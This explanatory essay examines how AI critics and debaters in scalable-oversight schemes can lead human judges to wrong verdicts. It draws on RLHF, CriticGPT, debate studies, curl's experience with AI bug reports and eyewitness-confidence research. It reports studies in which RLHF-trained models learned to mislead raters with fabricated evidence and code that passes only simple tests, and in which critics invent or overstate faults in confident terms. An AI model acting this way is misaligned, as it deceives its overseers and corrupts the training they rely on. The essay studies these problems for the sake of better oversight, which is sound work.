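# When a persuasive AI critic leads human judges to wrong conclusions

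## AI critics, human judges and the two ways a judge can be misled

An AI critic is a language model that reads a question and an answer and describes apparent faults in the answer. Researchers build critics to help people assess work they would struggle to check alone. The judge, usually a person, decides whether the answer is right. A critic can point out a mistake the judge would have missed. It can also report a fault that does not exist, and a judge who believes the report may reach a worse verdict than without the critic.

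Here is an invented example. A user asks for a short Python program that removes repeated names from a list and keeps the remaining names in their original order. A model answers:

```
def unique(names):
    seen = set()
    result = []
    for name in names:
        if name not in seen:
            seen.add(name)
            result.append(name)
    return result
```

The program is correct. It goes through the list, keeps each name the first time it appears and skips it afterwards. A critic then writes that the program stores the names in a set, that Python sets have no guaranteed order, and that the names may therefore come back scrambled. The first two claims are true, but the program uses the set only to check which names it has already seen, and it returns the names from a separate list that keeps their order. The rater, a contractor who knows some Python and has other answers to rate,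 remembers learning that sets are unordered and marks the program down. A quick test run might not have convinced the rater that the critic was wrong, because the critic claimed only that the order *may* change.

### How ratings train a model

The low mark matters because developers use such marks to shape the next version of the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks this method, known as RLHF, into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, for instance by having people compare several answers to one question, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, they score the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

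The training data doesn't record the rater's reasons. William Saunders and colleagues point out in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), an early study of model-written criticism, that people typically spend several minutes on a comparison that yields a single bit of information. In the invented case, that bit is wrong, and the data doesn't show that a remark about sets produced it. One wrong bit among many thousands does little harm, because scattered errors tend to cancel out. But if the remark convinces most of the raters who read it, their errors will lean the same way, so the reward model will learn to score such programs low and the language model will learn to avoid writing them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI paper that introduced a critic called CriticGPT, acknowledges that critics may remove some human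 biases and introduce new ones, and that consistent biases in the ratings may degrade the training.

Developers no longer rely on RLHF alone. They could check the name program with automatic tests, and Lambert describes a newer method that trains models on such verifiable rewards. Tasks that can't be tested this way still require judgement. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples summarising long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. Developers increasingly use another AI model to rate answers to these tasks. Many experiments on critics and debates also use a language model as the judge because it is cheaper than a person, and it is an open question how far their results apply to people.

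### Why raters need help

RLHF rests on the idea that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give the example of a robot doing a backflip, which a person can judge without being able to demonstrate. They also note that the idea fails when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to detect.

This happens in fairly ordinary work. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an experiment in which human evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that as ChatGPT became more accurate, its remaining mistakes became subtler and harder for raters to spot.

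In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards that imitate human ratings, one set to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after the training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. In one of the question-answering set-ups, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, although the model had barely improved at the task. The trained models cherry-picked or fabricated evidence, and they wrote faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people tend to run. The models were small by present standards, and the time limits probably raised the level of error, though the limits were the same before and after training. Raters also have a reason to rush outside the experiment, because companies often pay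 them by the item.

Showing the rater a written list of mistakes is the natural remedy, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, presents it that way. In principle, the rater need not trust the critic, because checking a passage the critic has flagged takes less time than searching the whole answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls the results in practice promising but mixed, and the name program suggests one reason. To check the criticism, the rater needed to understand how the program used the set, and the rater did not have enough of that knowledge. McAleese and colleagues warn that hallucinated bugs could lead people into mistakes they might otherwise have avoided, and OpenAI confirms that raters sometimes mislabel answers after reading about problems that are not there.

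### False alarms and misses

A judge deciding whether to accept an answer can err by rejecting a sound one (a false alarm) or accepting a faulty one (a miss). A hallucinated critique, which reports a fault the answer does not have, makes a false alarm more likely, while a persuasive defence of a faulty answer makes a miss more likely.

The term "false positive" can be confusing here. Wen and colleagues use it to mean a miss, where the judge accepts a wrong answer, and so do Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Someone who thinks of a critic as a bug detector would use it for the opposite error, where the critic reports a bug that isn't there.

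Distinguishing the two errors matters because a critic can reduce one while increasing the other. Suppose a judge assesses 100 answers, 80 sound and 20 faulty. The numbers below are invented.

| | Judge alone | Judge with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answers accepted | 72 | 52 |
| False alarms | 8 | 28 |
| Faulty answers rejected | 8 | 14 |
| Misses | 12 | 6 |
| Correct verdicts in total | 80 | 66 |

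The critic halved the judge's misses but also led to 14 fewer correct verdicts, so an experimenter who counted only misses would overlook the overall decline. Total accuracy can mislead too, since a judge who accepted all 100 answers unread would also score 80. Kenton and colleagues therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which draws on all four kinds of verdict. It multiplies the sound answers accepted by the faulty answers rejected, subtracts the product of false alarms and misses, and divides the result by the square root of (all accepted × all rejected × all sound × all faulty). A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores about 0. In the table, the coefficient falls from 0.33 to 0.28.

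Most of the research concentrates on misses. Wen and colleagues report a separate rate for misses but count false alarms only in the overall error rate. Elasky and colleagues count both but worry more about misses, because in training a miss reinforces flawed reasoning, whereas a false alarm only withholds reward from a good answer. This argument seems right for scattered false alarms, but it is less convincing when raters compare answers, because the reward that the sound answer loses then goes to the other answer. It is weaker still when developers also train the critic. In Kenton and colleagues' set-up, the critic's reward rises as the answerer's falls, so every false alarm rewards the critic for the false criticism that caused it.

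Some experiments cannot separate the two errors. When a judge chooses between a right answer and a wrong one, every bad verdict both accepts a faulty answer and rejects a sound one. Other experiments lack an answer key. McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, and asked people to look again wherever the critic reported a problem. In 24% of those cases, the reviewers found that the critique justified a substantially lower rating. When second raters looked at "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Most of the gap probably comes from real mistakes that the first rater missed. But some of the lower ratings may be false alarms caused by the critic, and it is impossible to tell how many from the two percentages.

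### Critic, consultancy and debate

Experiments differ in who speaks to the judge and whether anyone replies. In the simplest arrangement, a single critic comments on the answer before the judge decides. The critic's instructions matter a lot, because a critic that has to object will object to sound answers too. Kenton and colleagues tried one prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions and attack only material flaws, and another that told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree or disagree with the answer.

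In consultancy, one AI adviser argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. The term comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), in which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues assigned the adviser the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, and let the judge ask questions. They designed consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which raters cannot tell true answers from false ones and training therefore produces models that merely sound truthful. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares this assigned version with an "open" one, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Ordinary chatbot use is close to open consultancy, since one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes that situation as having the structure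 of consultancy.

In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and one side's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues, who proposed it, base their case on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example about choosing a holiday, one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and a judge who heard only this would reject Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks, which answers the objection. A lone critic has no opponent to reply to its objections. Irving and colleagues note that the flaws a critic reports can have flaws of their own, and debate gives the opposing debater a reason to point them out.

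Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that assigned consultancy is a weak baseline for debate. In their view, the common finding that debate beats consultancy shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Researchers also now use the word "debate" more broadly. Kenton and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues apply it to an answerer and a critic even when the answerer never replies to the criticism, so some of their results on debate are evidence about a lone critic.

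### Why courts offer a comparison

Jurors have long faced a similar problem when they must reach a verdict using testimony from specialists, such as DNA analysts or structural engineers, whose work they cannot check. An Alignment Forum post, *parallels between ai safety by debate and evidence law*, points out that trials are among the few high-stakes arguments in which rules limit what each side may present, and that many of these limits exist because the people who decide the facts are fallible. For example, Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a court exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. The post suggests that AI debates could similarly have a mediator who screens out certain kinds of argument before the judge sees them.

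Researchers have also informally tested lay judges and specialist debaters outside court. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, describes a debate on a question in theoretical computer science in which one expert told the truth and the other lied. The lay judge had misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that a judge can go wrong even if the liar is not especially skilful.

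The comparison with courts has limits. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and the opposing lawyer can question the witness in front of the jury. An AI critic cannot be prosecuted, and developers can penalise it in training for false criticisms only when somebody recognises them as false, which a misled judge has failed to do. Written criticism also lacks the signals that people look for in a speaker. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists tone of voice, eye contact and the extra time it takes to construct a plausible lie, and recommends that experiments remove such "tells", because they could help an honest human debater win for reasons that would not apply to an AI.

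The other limit is that experiments on jurors rarely have known true answers, which the same essay puts first among its requirements for a useful experiment. Most experiments with AI critics and debates meet this requirement by using questions with an answer key. When researchers write a fictional trial, however, there is often no fact about whether the defendant did it, so they cannot score the verdict as right or wrong. They can vary the quality of an expert's evidence and see whether verdicts change with it, or measure how far a confident witness moves the jury. These results are good evidence about what persuades lay people, but much weaker evidence about how often persuasion leads them to a wrong verdict.

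## Why AI critics report faults that do not exist

One cause is that the critic may be required to find fault. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues trained a model to criticise summaries and forced it to produce a criticism even when the summary was perfect. For one answer to a question about ways of accompanying Bach's motets, the model estimated only an 18% chance of a flaw but still produced three criticisms, including that the answer should explain what "a cappella" means. A human labeller rejected all three.

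The researchers also trained the model to score how likely each criticism was to be valid and helpful, so that a developer could drop the weak ones. But a model that has misread the text may also misjudge its own criticism. In another case, the model objected that a short story did not support part of a summary's account of a quarrelling couple. It gave this objection a score of 0.886 out of 1, but the labeller rejected it.

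### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

That model learned by imitating criticisms that people had written. CriticGPT, which OpenAI presented two years later, learned from people's ratings of critiques, through much the same RLHF procedure that produced ChatGPT. But people rating a critique of an ordinary answer often don't know what is wrong with the answer, or whether anything is, so McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert faults into answers.

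Contractors took ChatGPT answers containing Python code, edited each one to introduce a subtle bug, and described the bug as if a code reviewer had caught it. In one of the paper's examples, the original code creates several separate empty lists, while the altered code creates several references to a single list, so a change made through one reference appears in all of them. To get hard bugs, the researchers asked contractors to confirm that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

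The contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one consisting of the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, missed other severe problems, contained a nitpick (a true but trivial complaint), and contained a "fake problem", and on how concise it was. The contractor also gave each critique an overall rating. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, and trained the critic, a GPT-4-family model, to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

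CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each answer. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It invented fewer problems than ChatGPT did when asked for the same kind of critique, but many more than people did, and McAleese and colleagues call the absolute rate "still quite high".

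### What the raters could not check

A rater who knows about a planted bug can see whether a critique found it, but has to check the critique's other comments from scratch. Contractors agreed much more often on whether a critique had caught the planted bug than on whether it contained an invented one. The reward model was therefore trained on fairly reliable ratings of whether critiques caught bugs, but much noisier ratings of whether they made them up.

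A sample critique in McAleese and colleagues' paper shows how hard it can be to check a critic's complaints. CriticGPT complained that a program for encrypting and decrypting text imported its encryption library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure library, and that it ignored a tag for detecting tampering with the message. The researchers note that at least one of the comments is a hallucination, but they don't say which. To judge the complaint about the name, a rater would have to know how two similarly named libraries are installed. The researchers observed that contractors sometimes lacked such knowledge of particular Python libraries.

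If a rater can't check a false claim about a fault, it may well look like expertise, and the critique may earn a higher rating for including it. Training then makes similar claims more common. The raters must have recognised many false claims, because CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT. But training can only remove the kinds of false claim that raters notice, so those that remain will tend to sound right.

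Planting bugs made the ratings more reliable, but it also made faults far more common in training than in ordinary use. Most of the training answers contained a serious fault, so the critic had little practice with sound ones. Critics trained only on unaltered answers performed much worse, and the researchers suspect this was because raters disagreed too often when they had no known bug to refer to.

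The problem can also arise without human raters. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic on school mathematics problems with known answers. A second model solved each problem, read the criticism and revised its solution. Under one reward scheme, the critic earned 1 point when a wrong solution became right, 0.2 when a right solution stayed right, and nothing when the revised solution was wrong. The critic became better at getting wrong solutions corrected, but its criticism still led the other model to replace right solutions with wrong ones. Schemes that did not favour corrections in this way made the critic too cautious, and it left many errors unreported.

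In each case, the critic got better at recognising either right or wrong solutions and worse at recognising the other. Xi and colleagues got better results by first rewarding the critic only for correctly judging whether a solution was right, then adding a reward for useful advice. On a harder set of mathematics problems, this critic judged 82.8% of solutions correctly, compared with 69.3% for the best of the other methods. Their method requires an answer key, but people most need critics for tasks without one.

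### More claims, more bugs and more false alarms

McAleese and colleagues found throughout their project that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. We would expect this if a critic is unsure of many of its claims, because reporting the doubtful ones along with those it is surest of catches more real bugs but also adds more mistakes.

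The more comments a critique contains, the more likely it is that at least one is false. If each comment independently has a 10% chance of being false, a critique with two comments has a 19% chance of containing a false claim (1 − 0.9²), and one with five has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵). The real increase may be steeper, since the last comments a critic adds are probably its weakest.

To control the trade-off, the researchers added a search that runs when the critic is in use and requires no retraining. The search makes the critic start a comment by highlighting a passage of the answer, samples four ways of continuing, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then makes the critic start another comment on each of those, and so on for four rounds. This produces 28 candidate critiques, and the search picks the one with the highest value of

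reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages.

The search adds the modifier to a critique's reward-model score once for each highlighted passage, so a critique with one more passage can win even if its score is lower by almost that amount. Suppose one critique highlights two passages and scores 2.0, while a longer one highlights four and scores 1.4. The shorter critique wins by 2.4 to 2.2 when the modifier is 0.2, but the longer one wins by 3.0 to 2.8 when it is 0.4. The four settings in the study produced critiques with an average of two, three, four or five highlighted passages. Higher settings made the critiques more comprehensive but also led to more invented and trivial complaints.

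The researchers did not know which setting was best for training, because finding out would have meant collecting ratings and training a separate model for each one, which was too expensive. The search also depends on the reward model, which predicts what raters will like, so it can filter out comments that raters would recognise as false but not ones that would fool them.

### Editing the critic's comments

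A person can do some of this filtering. In another part of the study, contractors wrote critiques in a form prefilled with CriticGPT's comments. They most often left a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often reworded one or added their own. The finished critiques contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own, but more than those of people working without it. OpenAI reports that a second rater preferred the joint critiques to those of unassisted people more than 60% of the time.

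The frequent deletions show that the contractors did not just accept the comments. But writing a critique was their whole task, and they had plenty of time for it. A rater who only has to score an answer has less reason to examine every comment. In the earlier experiment with summaries, Saunders and colleagues let labellers adopt the model's criticisms with a click, and labellers edited only 15.3% of the ones they adopted.

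### Discovery or persuasion?

When McAleese and colleagues had people recheck supposedly flawless ChatGPT answers, reviewers with a critique marked down 24% of the answers that the critic had flagged, while reviewers without one marked down 6% of "flawless" answers in general. Suppose the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, including every answer that an unaided second rater would have marked down. Unaided raters would then have marked down 24% of the flagged answers too (6 ÷ 25), and the critiques would have had no effect on the ratings. If the flagged answers were instead no worse than the rest, the critiques would account for 18 of the 24 percentage points, which could be real mistakes that the critiques revealed, false ones that the reviewers believed, or both. On these figures alone, persuasion could explain anything from none to three quarters of the lower ratings. A third group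 of raters, judging the flagged answers without the critiques, would have narrowed this range.

In an earlier, more informative check, Saunders and colleagues asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and to note what the flaw was. Other labellers then criticised the summaries, either alone or with the help of up to eight model-written criticisms. They found the deliberate flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without it. The writers of the summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 71% of the criticisms made with help and 73% of those made without it. The number of valid criticisms per summary was 0.96 with help and 0.62 without.

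The labellers therefore did not become noticeably less discriminating, but they made more criticisms overall, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. If the reviewers of the "flawless" answers had accepted false criticisms at the same 29% rate, about 7 of the 24 points would be due to them. This estimate is very rough because the rate comes from a different and easier task, in which people judged criticisms of their own work. Every one of those summaries also contained a flaw, so the check can't show how often a critic turns people against a sound answer. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that misleading criticisms of good answers may be indistinguishable from good criticisms of poor ones.

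In the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues mostly scored the critiques rather than the verdicts people reached after reading them, assuming that catching more bugs would lead to better ratings. They tested this assumption directly on difficult programming problems where automatic tests had already shown which of two solutions worked. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick the working solution and could not run the code. The critiques did not help them significantly. The researchers think the critic failed to find the bugs, since they had chosen pairs that were hard to tell apart and gave the critic one attempt at each solution.

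Saunders and colleagues found something similar when they asked people to compare summaries, using the combined judgement of five unaided people as the standard. Human-written critiques made a single rater significantly more accurate, but the gain from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. Critics have improved a great deal since both experiments, but the results are still a reason not to assume that a critic with a high bug count also improves people's verdicts.

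### How common faults are

The effect on verdicts also depends on how many of the answers are faulty. For example, a critic might flag 80% of faulty answers (its hit rate) and 15% of sound ones (its false-alarm rate), and a judge might reject every flagged answer and accept the rest. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers.

| | 10% of answers faulty | 50% of answers faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers flagged | 80 | 400 |
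| Sound answers flagged | 135 | 75 |
| Faulty answers not flagged | 20 | 100 |
| Errors if the judge always defers | 155 | 175 |
| Errors if the judge accepts everything | 100 | 500 |

The critic is equally good in both columns. Deferring to it prevents 325 errors when half the answers are faulty, but when a tenth are faulty, the judge would make fewer errors by accepting every answer unread.

The general condition is easy to derive. Write *p* for the share of answers that are faulty, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. A judge who always defers makes errors on a share *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*f* of the answers, and a judge who accepts everything makes errors on a share *p*. Deferring is better when the first quantity is smaller, which simplifies to

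*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Deferring to the critic helps only when more than half of its alarms are true, that is, when the fault rate times the hit rate exceeds the sound rate times the false-alarm rate. For the critic in the table, this happens once about 16% of the answers are faulty.

This calculation counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss does twice as much harm, deferring to the critic is already worthwhile at 10%, because 80 prevented misses then outweigh 135 false alarms. A judge with some skill can do better than accepting everything, so the critic must perform better to be worth deferring to.

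As the models that write the answers improve, their fault rate falls, and the same critic that used to improve verdicts can start to make them worse. This is a problem for developers, who want critics because good models make mistakes that are rare and hard to see. To remain useful to a judge who defers to it, a critic's false-alarm rate has to fall along with the fault rate.

In this example, flagging a faulty answer also counts as a hit even if the critic gives the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, with solutions that experts had checked. It scores separately whether a model recognises a solution as flawed and whether it identifies the actual flaw. One part contains arguments that give the right verdict on a program but misidentify its errors. A judge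 who believes such an argument reaches the right verdict, so counting errors in verdicts would not reveal the false criticism, and training on those verdicts could reward it.

### False reports from newer reviewers

CriticGPT saw only a short question and answer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's later code reviewer, which can read a whole code base and run programs. When GPT-5 received only the lines that a programmer had changed, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. It found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could also read the rest of the code and run it. Some false criticism thus comes from missing context. For example, a reviewer who sees only one file may report that a safety check is missing when another file performs it.

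Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs in order to avoid false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want a comment to appear only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm > 0.

If checking a comment took no time and a false alarm did as much harm as a correct comment did good, a comment would be worth making only if it were more likely right than wrong, as in the base-rate example. Because checking does take time, the probability that the comment is right must be higher still.

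They make the opposite choice for the automatic checks that help train code-writing models. They put catching mistakes first and accept over-sensitive checks, but warn that a model may respond by writing overly cautious or stylised code.

In use, programmers changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding model. These percentages don't measure how many comments were correct, because programmers may ignore a true but trivial comment or change sound code because of a false one.

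Scientific papers are harder still, because they rarely come with tests. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 AI reviewers with human ones on papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences. The models received only the text of each paper, yet every model sometimes commented on the figures. They did so less than once in twenty papers, and a few of these comments may have been based on captions. The test covers only one kind of invention, which is easy to identify.

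Deng and colleagues also used a language model to score the correctness of the reviewers' comments, based on how well they agreed with human comments that had held up after authors and other reviewers replied. Human reviewers scored 3.55 out of 5. Five of the models scored higher, led by GPT-5.2 with 3.91, and 13 scored lower. The model with the highest score for clarity, well above the human level, was among those 13, so a reader could easily mistake its clarity for accuracy.

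Human reviewers are a flawed standard too. In 37% of human reviews, the researchers found at least one comment that the paper's authors had disputed and that seemed wrong given the summary by the person overseeing the reviews. Doctoral students who rechecked a sample of these decisions agreed with only two thirds of them.

Some of the best first-hand evidence comes from curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that runs on billions of devices. Curl used to pay people who reported security holes, and AI tools made it easy to send in invented ones. The Linux news site LWN reports that lead developer Daniel Stenberg asked reporters to declare their use of AI, banned offenders and shamed some in public. None of this worked well enough, and curl ended the payments in January 2026.

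The reports then improved quickly. In May, curl received an analysis by Anthropic's model Mythos that listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the security team spent hours on them and found one real vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false positives, which described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains. The errors were concentrated in these more serious claims, with barely any false positives among about twenty other reports that the model had presented only as ordinary bugs.

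By the autumn, Stenberg considered invented reports practically gone, although AI had played some part in every report that curl had received in recent months. In November, another Anthropic service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five of them and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, partly because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Only four reports, about 9%, described no real fault, so the main problem had become exaggeration. But one of those four described curl's correct behaviour as a security hole and recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

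## Why judges believe confident speakers

When people have no other information, they take confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Even curl's maintainers needed hours to check the vulnerabilities that Anthropic's model had labeled "confirmed". A judge with less expertise or time may have little to go on except how confident the critic sounds.

### When confidence is a good guide

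Believing confident speakers is often reasonable. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, note that in several earlier experiments on advice, more confident advisers also tended to be more accurate, so people who followed them were using real information. According to MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), people start by assuming that confidence is a valid cue, but stop relying on it alone once they have evidence of the speaker's calibration, meaning how closely the speaker's confidence matches how often they are right.

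How much a confident tone should count depends on how often the speaker uses it when wrong. Suppose half of a critic's criticisms are true, and the critic sounds certain in 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. Out of 200 criticisms, it will sound certain in 80 true ones and 40 false ones, so a confident criticism is true two times in three. In general,

odds that a confident claim is true = odds that any claim is true × (share of true claims made confidently ÷ share of false claims made confidently).

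If a second critic sounds certain in 95% of both its true and its false criticisms, the fraction in brackets equals 1, so the critic's tone carries no information. But a judge who is used to the first critic may still assume that two in three of the second critic's confident claims are true, and so believe too many of the false ones.

### Jurors and eyewitnesses

Research on eyewitnesses shows how people respond to confidence when it is a poor guide to accuracy. Psychologists who stage a crime also know which witnesses picked out the right person, whereas much jury research has no known right answer.

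*Mistaken identification* (Cutler and Penrod, 1995) describes a 1979 experiment in which Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson staged a crime in front of 127 students, who then tried to identify the culprit from six photographs. The researchers cross-examined 24 witnesses who had chosen correctly and 18 who had chosen wrongly, while 201 other students acted as jurors and judged whether the identifications were right. When the questions were neutral, jurors believed mistaken witnesses 86% of the time and accurate ones 76% of the time. When the researchers asked leading questions, as lawyers typically do in cross-examination, jurors believed accurate witnesses more often than mistaken ones, but they still believed the mistaken ones 73% of the time.

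The witnesses' confidence correlated at 0.53 with whether jurors believed them, but at only 0.05 with whether the jurors' decisions were correct. On this scale, 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Two years later, Lindsay, Wells and Rumpel varied how well witnesses could see a thief, for example by changing how long the thief was in view. Jurors then watched filmed cross-examinations.

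| | Poor view | Moderate view | Good view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifications that were correct | 33% | 50% | 74% |
| Confident witnesses whom jurors believed | 76% | 76% | 78% |
| Hesitant witnesses whom jurors believed | 47% | 54% | 76% |

The jurors considered how good the witness's view had been when the witness was hesitant, but when the witness was confident, they believed about three quarters of the identifications, however poor the view. This is a more serious problem than giving confidence too much weight, because the jurors had better evidence and confidence made them ignore it. An AI critic's confident tone could similarly distract a judge from the passage in the answer that shows the criticism is false.

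Cutler and Penrod conclude from these studies that jurors give too little weight to viewing conditions and rely partly on a witness's confidence and memory for minor details, which tend to be poor predictors of accuracy. Mock jurors did no better in a more realistic 1989 experiment, in which lawyers and advanced law students questioned the witnesses in a real courtroom. They convicted in 68% of cases with an accurate witness and 70% with a mistaken one.

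Jurors in real trials have also believed confident witnesses who were wrong. In 1993, a jury convicted Shaun Deckinga, a carpenter from Duluth, Minnesota, of two bank robberies after three tellers said they were positive or sure that he was the robber. Jurors told a newspaper that they had convicted him because the tellers seemed so sure. Another man soon confessed to the robberies.

Psychologists once commonly said that an eyewitness's confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite a review in which 18 of 31 studies found no significant correlation between the two, whereas in surveys 56% of jurors and 75% of prosecutors believed that they go together. The jurors and prosecutors were partly right. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, found that confidence can be a reliable guide if the police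 run the line-up properly and record how sure the witness is at the first identification. Gary Wells, who took part in all the experiments described above, thus helped to correct the earlier view. This correction applies to confidence under good conditions and doesn't change the finding that jurors rely on confidence when conditions are bad.

By the time of a trial, a witness's confidence is often a poor guide to accuracy, because it can change while the identification stays the same. In another experiment from 1981, Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay warned some witnesses that the cross-examiner would look for inconsistencies and told them to prepare. Among mistaken witnesses, this raised average confidence from 3.83 to 6.08 on a seven-point scale, and the share of jurors who believed them rose from 44% to 73%. Accurate witnesses, who were already fairly confident, hardly changed. The experiment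 used only 38 witnesses, and the effect on jurors' beliefs narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the effect on confidence was clearer.

News about other witnesses can have a similar effect. Luus and Wells (1994) studied only witnesses who had picked the wrong person. Those who heard that a second witness had chosen the same person rated their confidence at 8.8 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for those who heard nothing. When the experimenters told them within two minutes that the second witness had withdrawn the identification, their confidence was still 8.5. Jurors who later evaluated the statements rated the more confident witnesses as more accurate.

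### Experts who sound too sure

An AI critic is more like an expert witness than an eyewitness, because an expert draws on specialist knowledge that jurors lack. In *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality*, Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster (2009) filmed actors playing a forensic expert who testifies that a convicted murderer is likely to be violent again. In the low-confidence version, the expert spoke haltingly in a shaky voice. In the medium-confidence version, the expert spoke steadily and was "reasonably certain". In the high-confidence version, the expert spoke loudly and fast, leaned forward and was "certain". Each of 299 students watched one version, rated the expert's credibility and said how likely they were to recommend a death sentence.

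The students found the medium-confidence expert the most credible and the low-confidence expert by far the least. They also rated the medium-confidence expert as more likeable and trustworthy than the highly confident one. This partly contradicts the confidence heuristic, which predicts that credibility keeps rising with confidence. The researchers suggest that the students may have seen the highly confident expert's refusal to admit uncertainty as cockiness, and the fast speech and forward posture as trying too hard.

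However, the students did not rate the high version as significantly more *confident* than the medium one. The expert may therefore have lost credibility by being pushy rather than by sounding too certain, and much of that pushiness would disappear in a written criticism. An expert's use of technical language may matter more in writing. Cramer and colleagues cite earlier research by William O'Barr, in which mock jurors found experts more convincing when they used everyday terms than when they used jargon and referred to people impersonally.

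Students who found the expert more credible were more inclined to recommend a death sentence. When the researchers separated the parts of credibility, this link held for how knowledgeable and trustworthy the expert seemed, but how confident or likeable the expert seemed made no separate difference. This fits the idea that confidence persuades people because they take it as a sign of knowledge.

Because the case was fictional, the experiment can't show which manner leads to better decisions. A moderate tone is also no safeguard in itself. If people rate "reasonably certain" more highly than "certain", a critic that learns from their ratings could start using the milder phrase for both true and false criticisms.

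### What happens when the error shows

Confidence can also count against a speaker. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney et al., 2007) showed that an error damages a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant one's. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the two experiments. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript, which differed in whether the key witness was confident and whether the witness was wrong about when a thief had left the victim's room. The students found the confident witness more credible when the witness made no mistake, but the hesitant witness more credible when there was one.

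In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident and a hesitant witness, and at first tended to believe the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the hesitant witness more credible, even though neither witness had said anything new about the accident.

Discounting informants whose confidence does not match their accuracy seems to be a fairly advanced skill. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults did this but children of five and six did not, although the children did consider confidence and accuracy separately.

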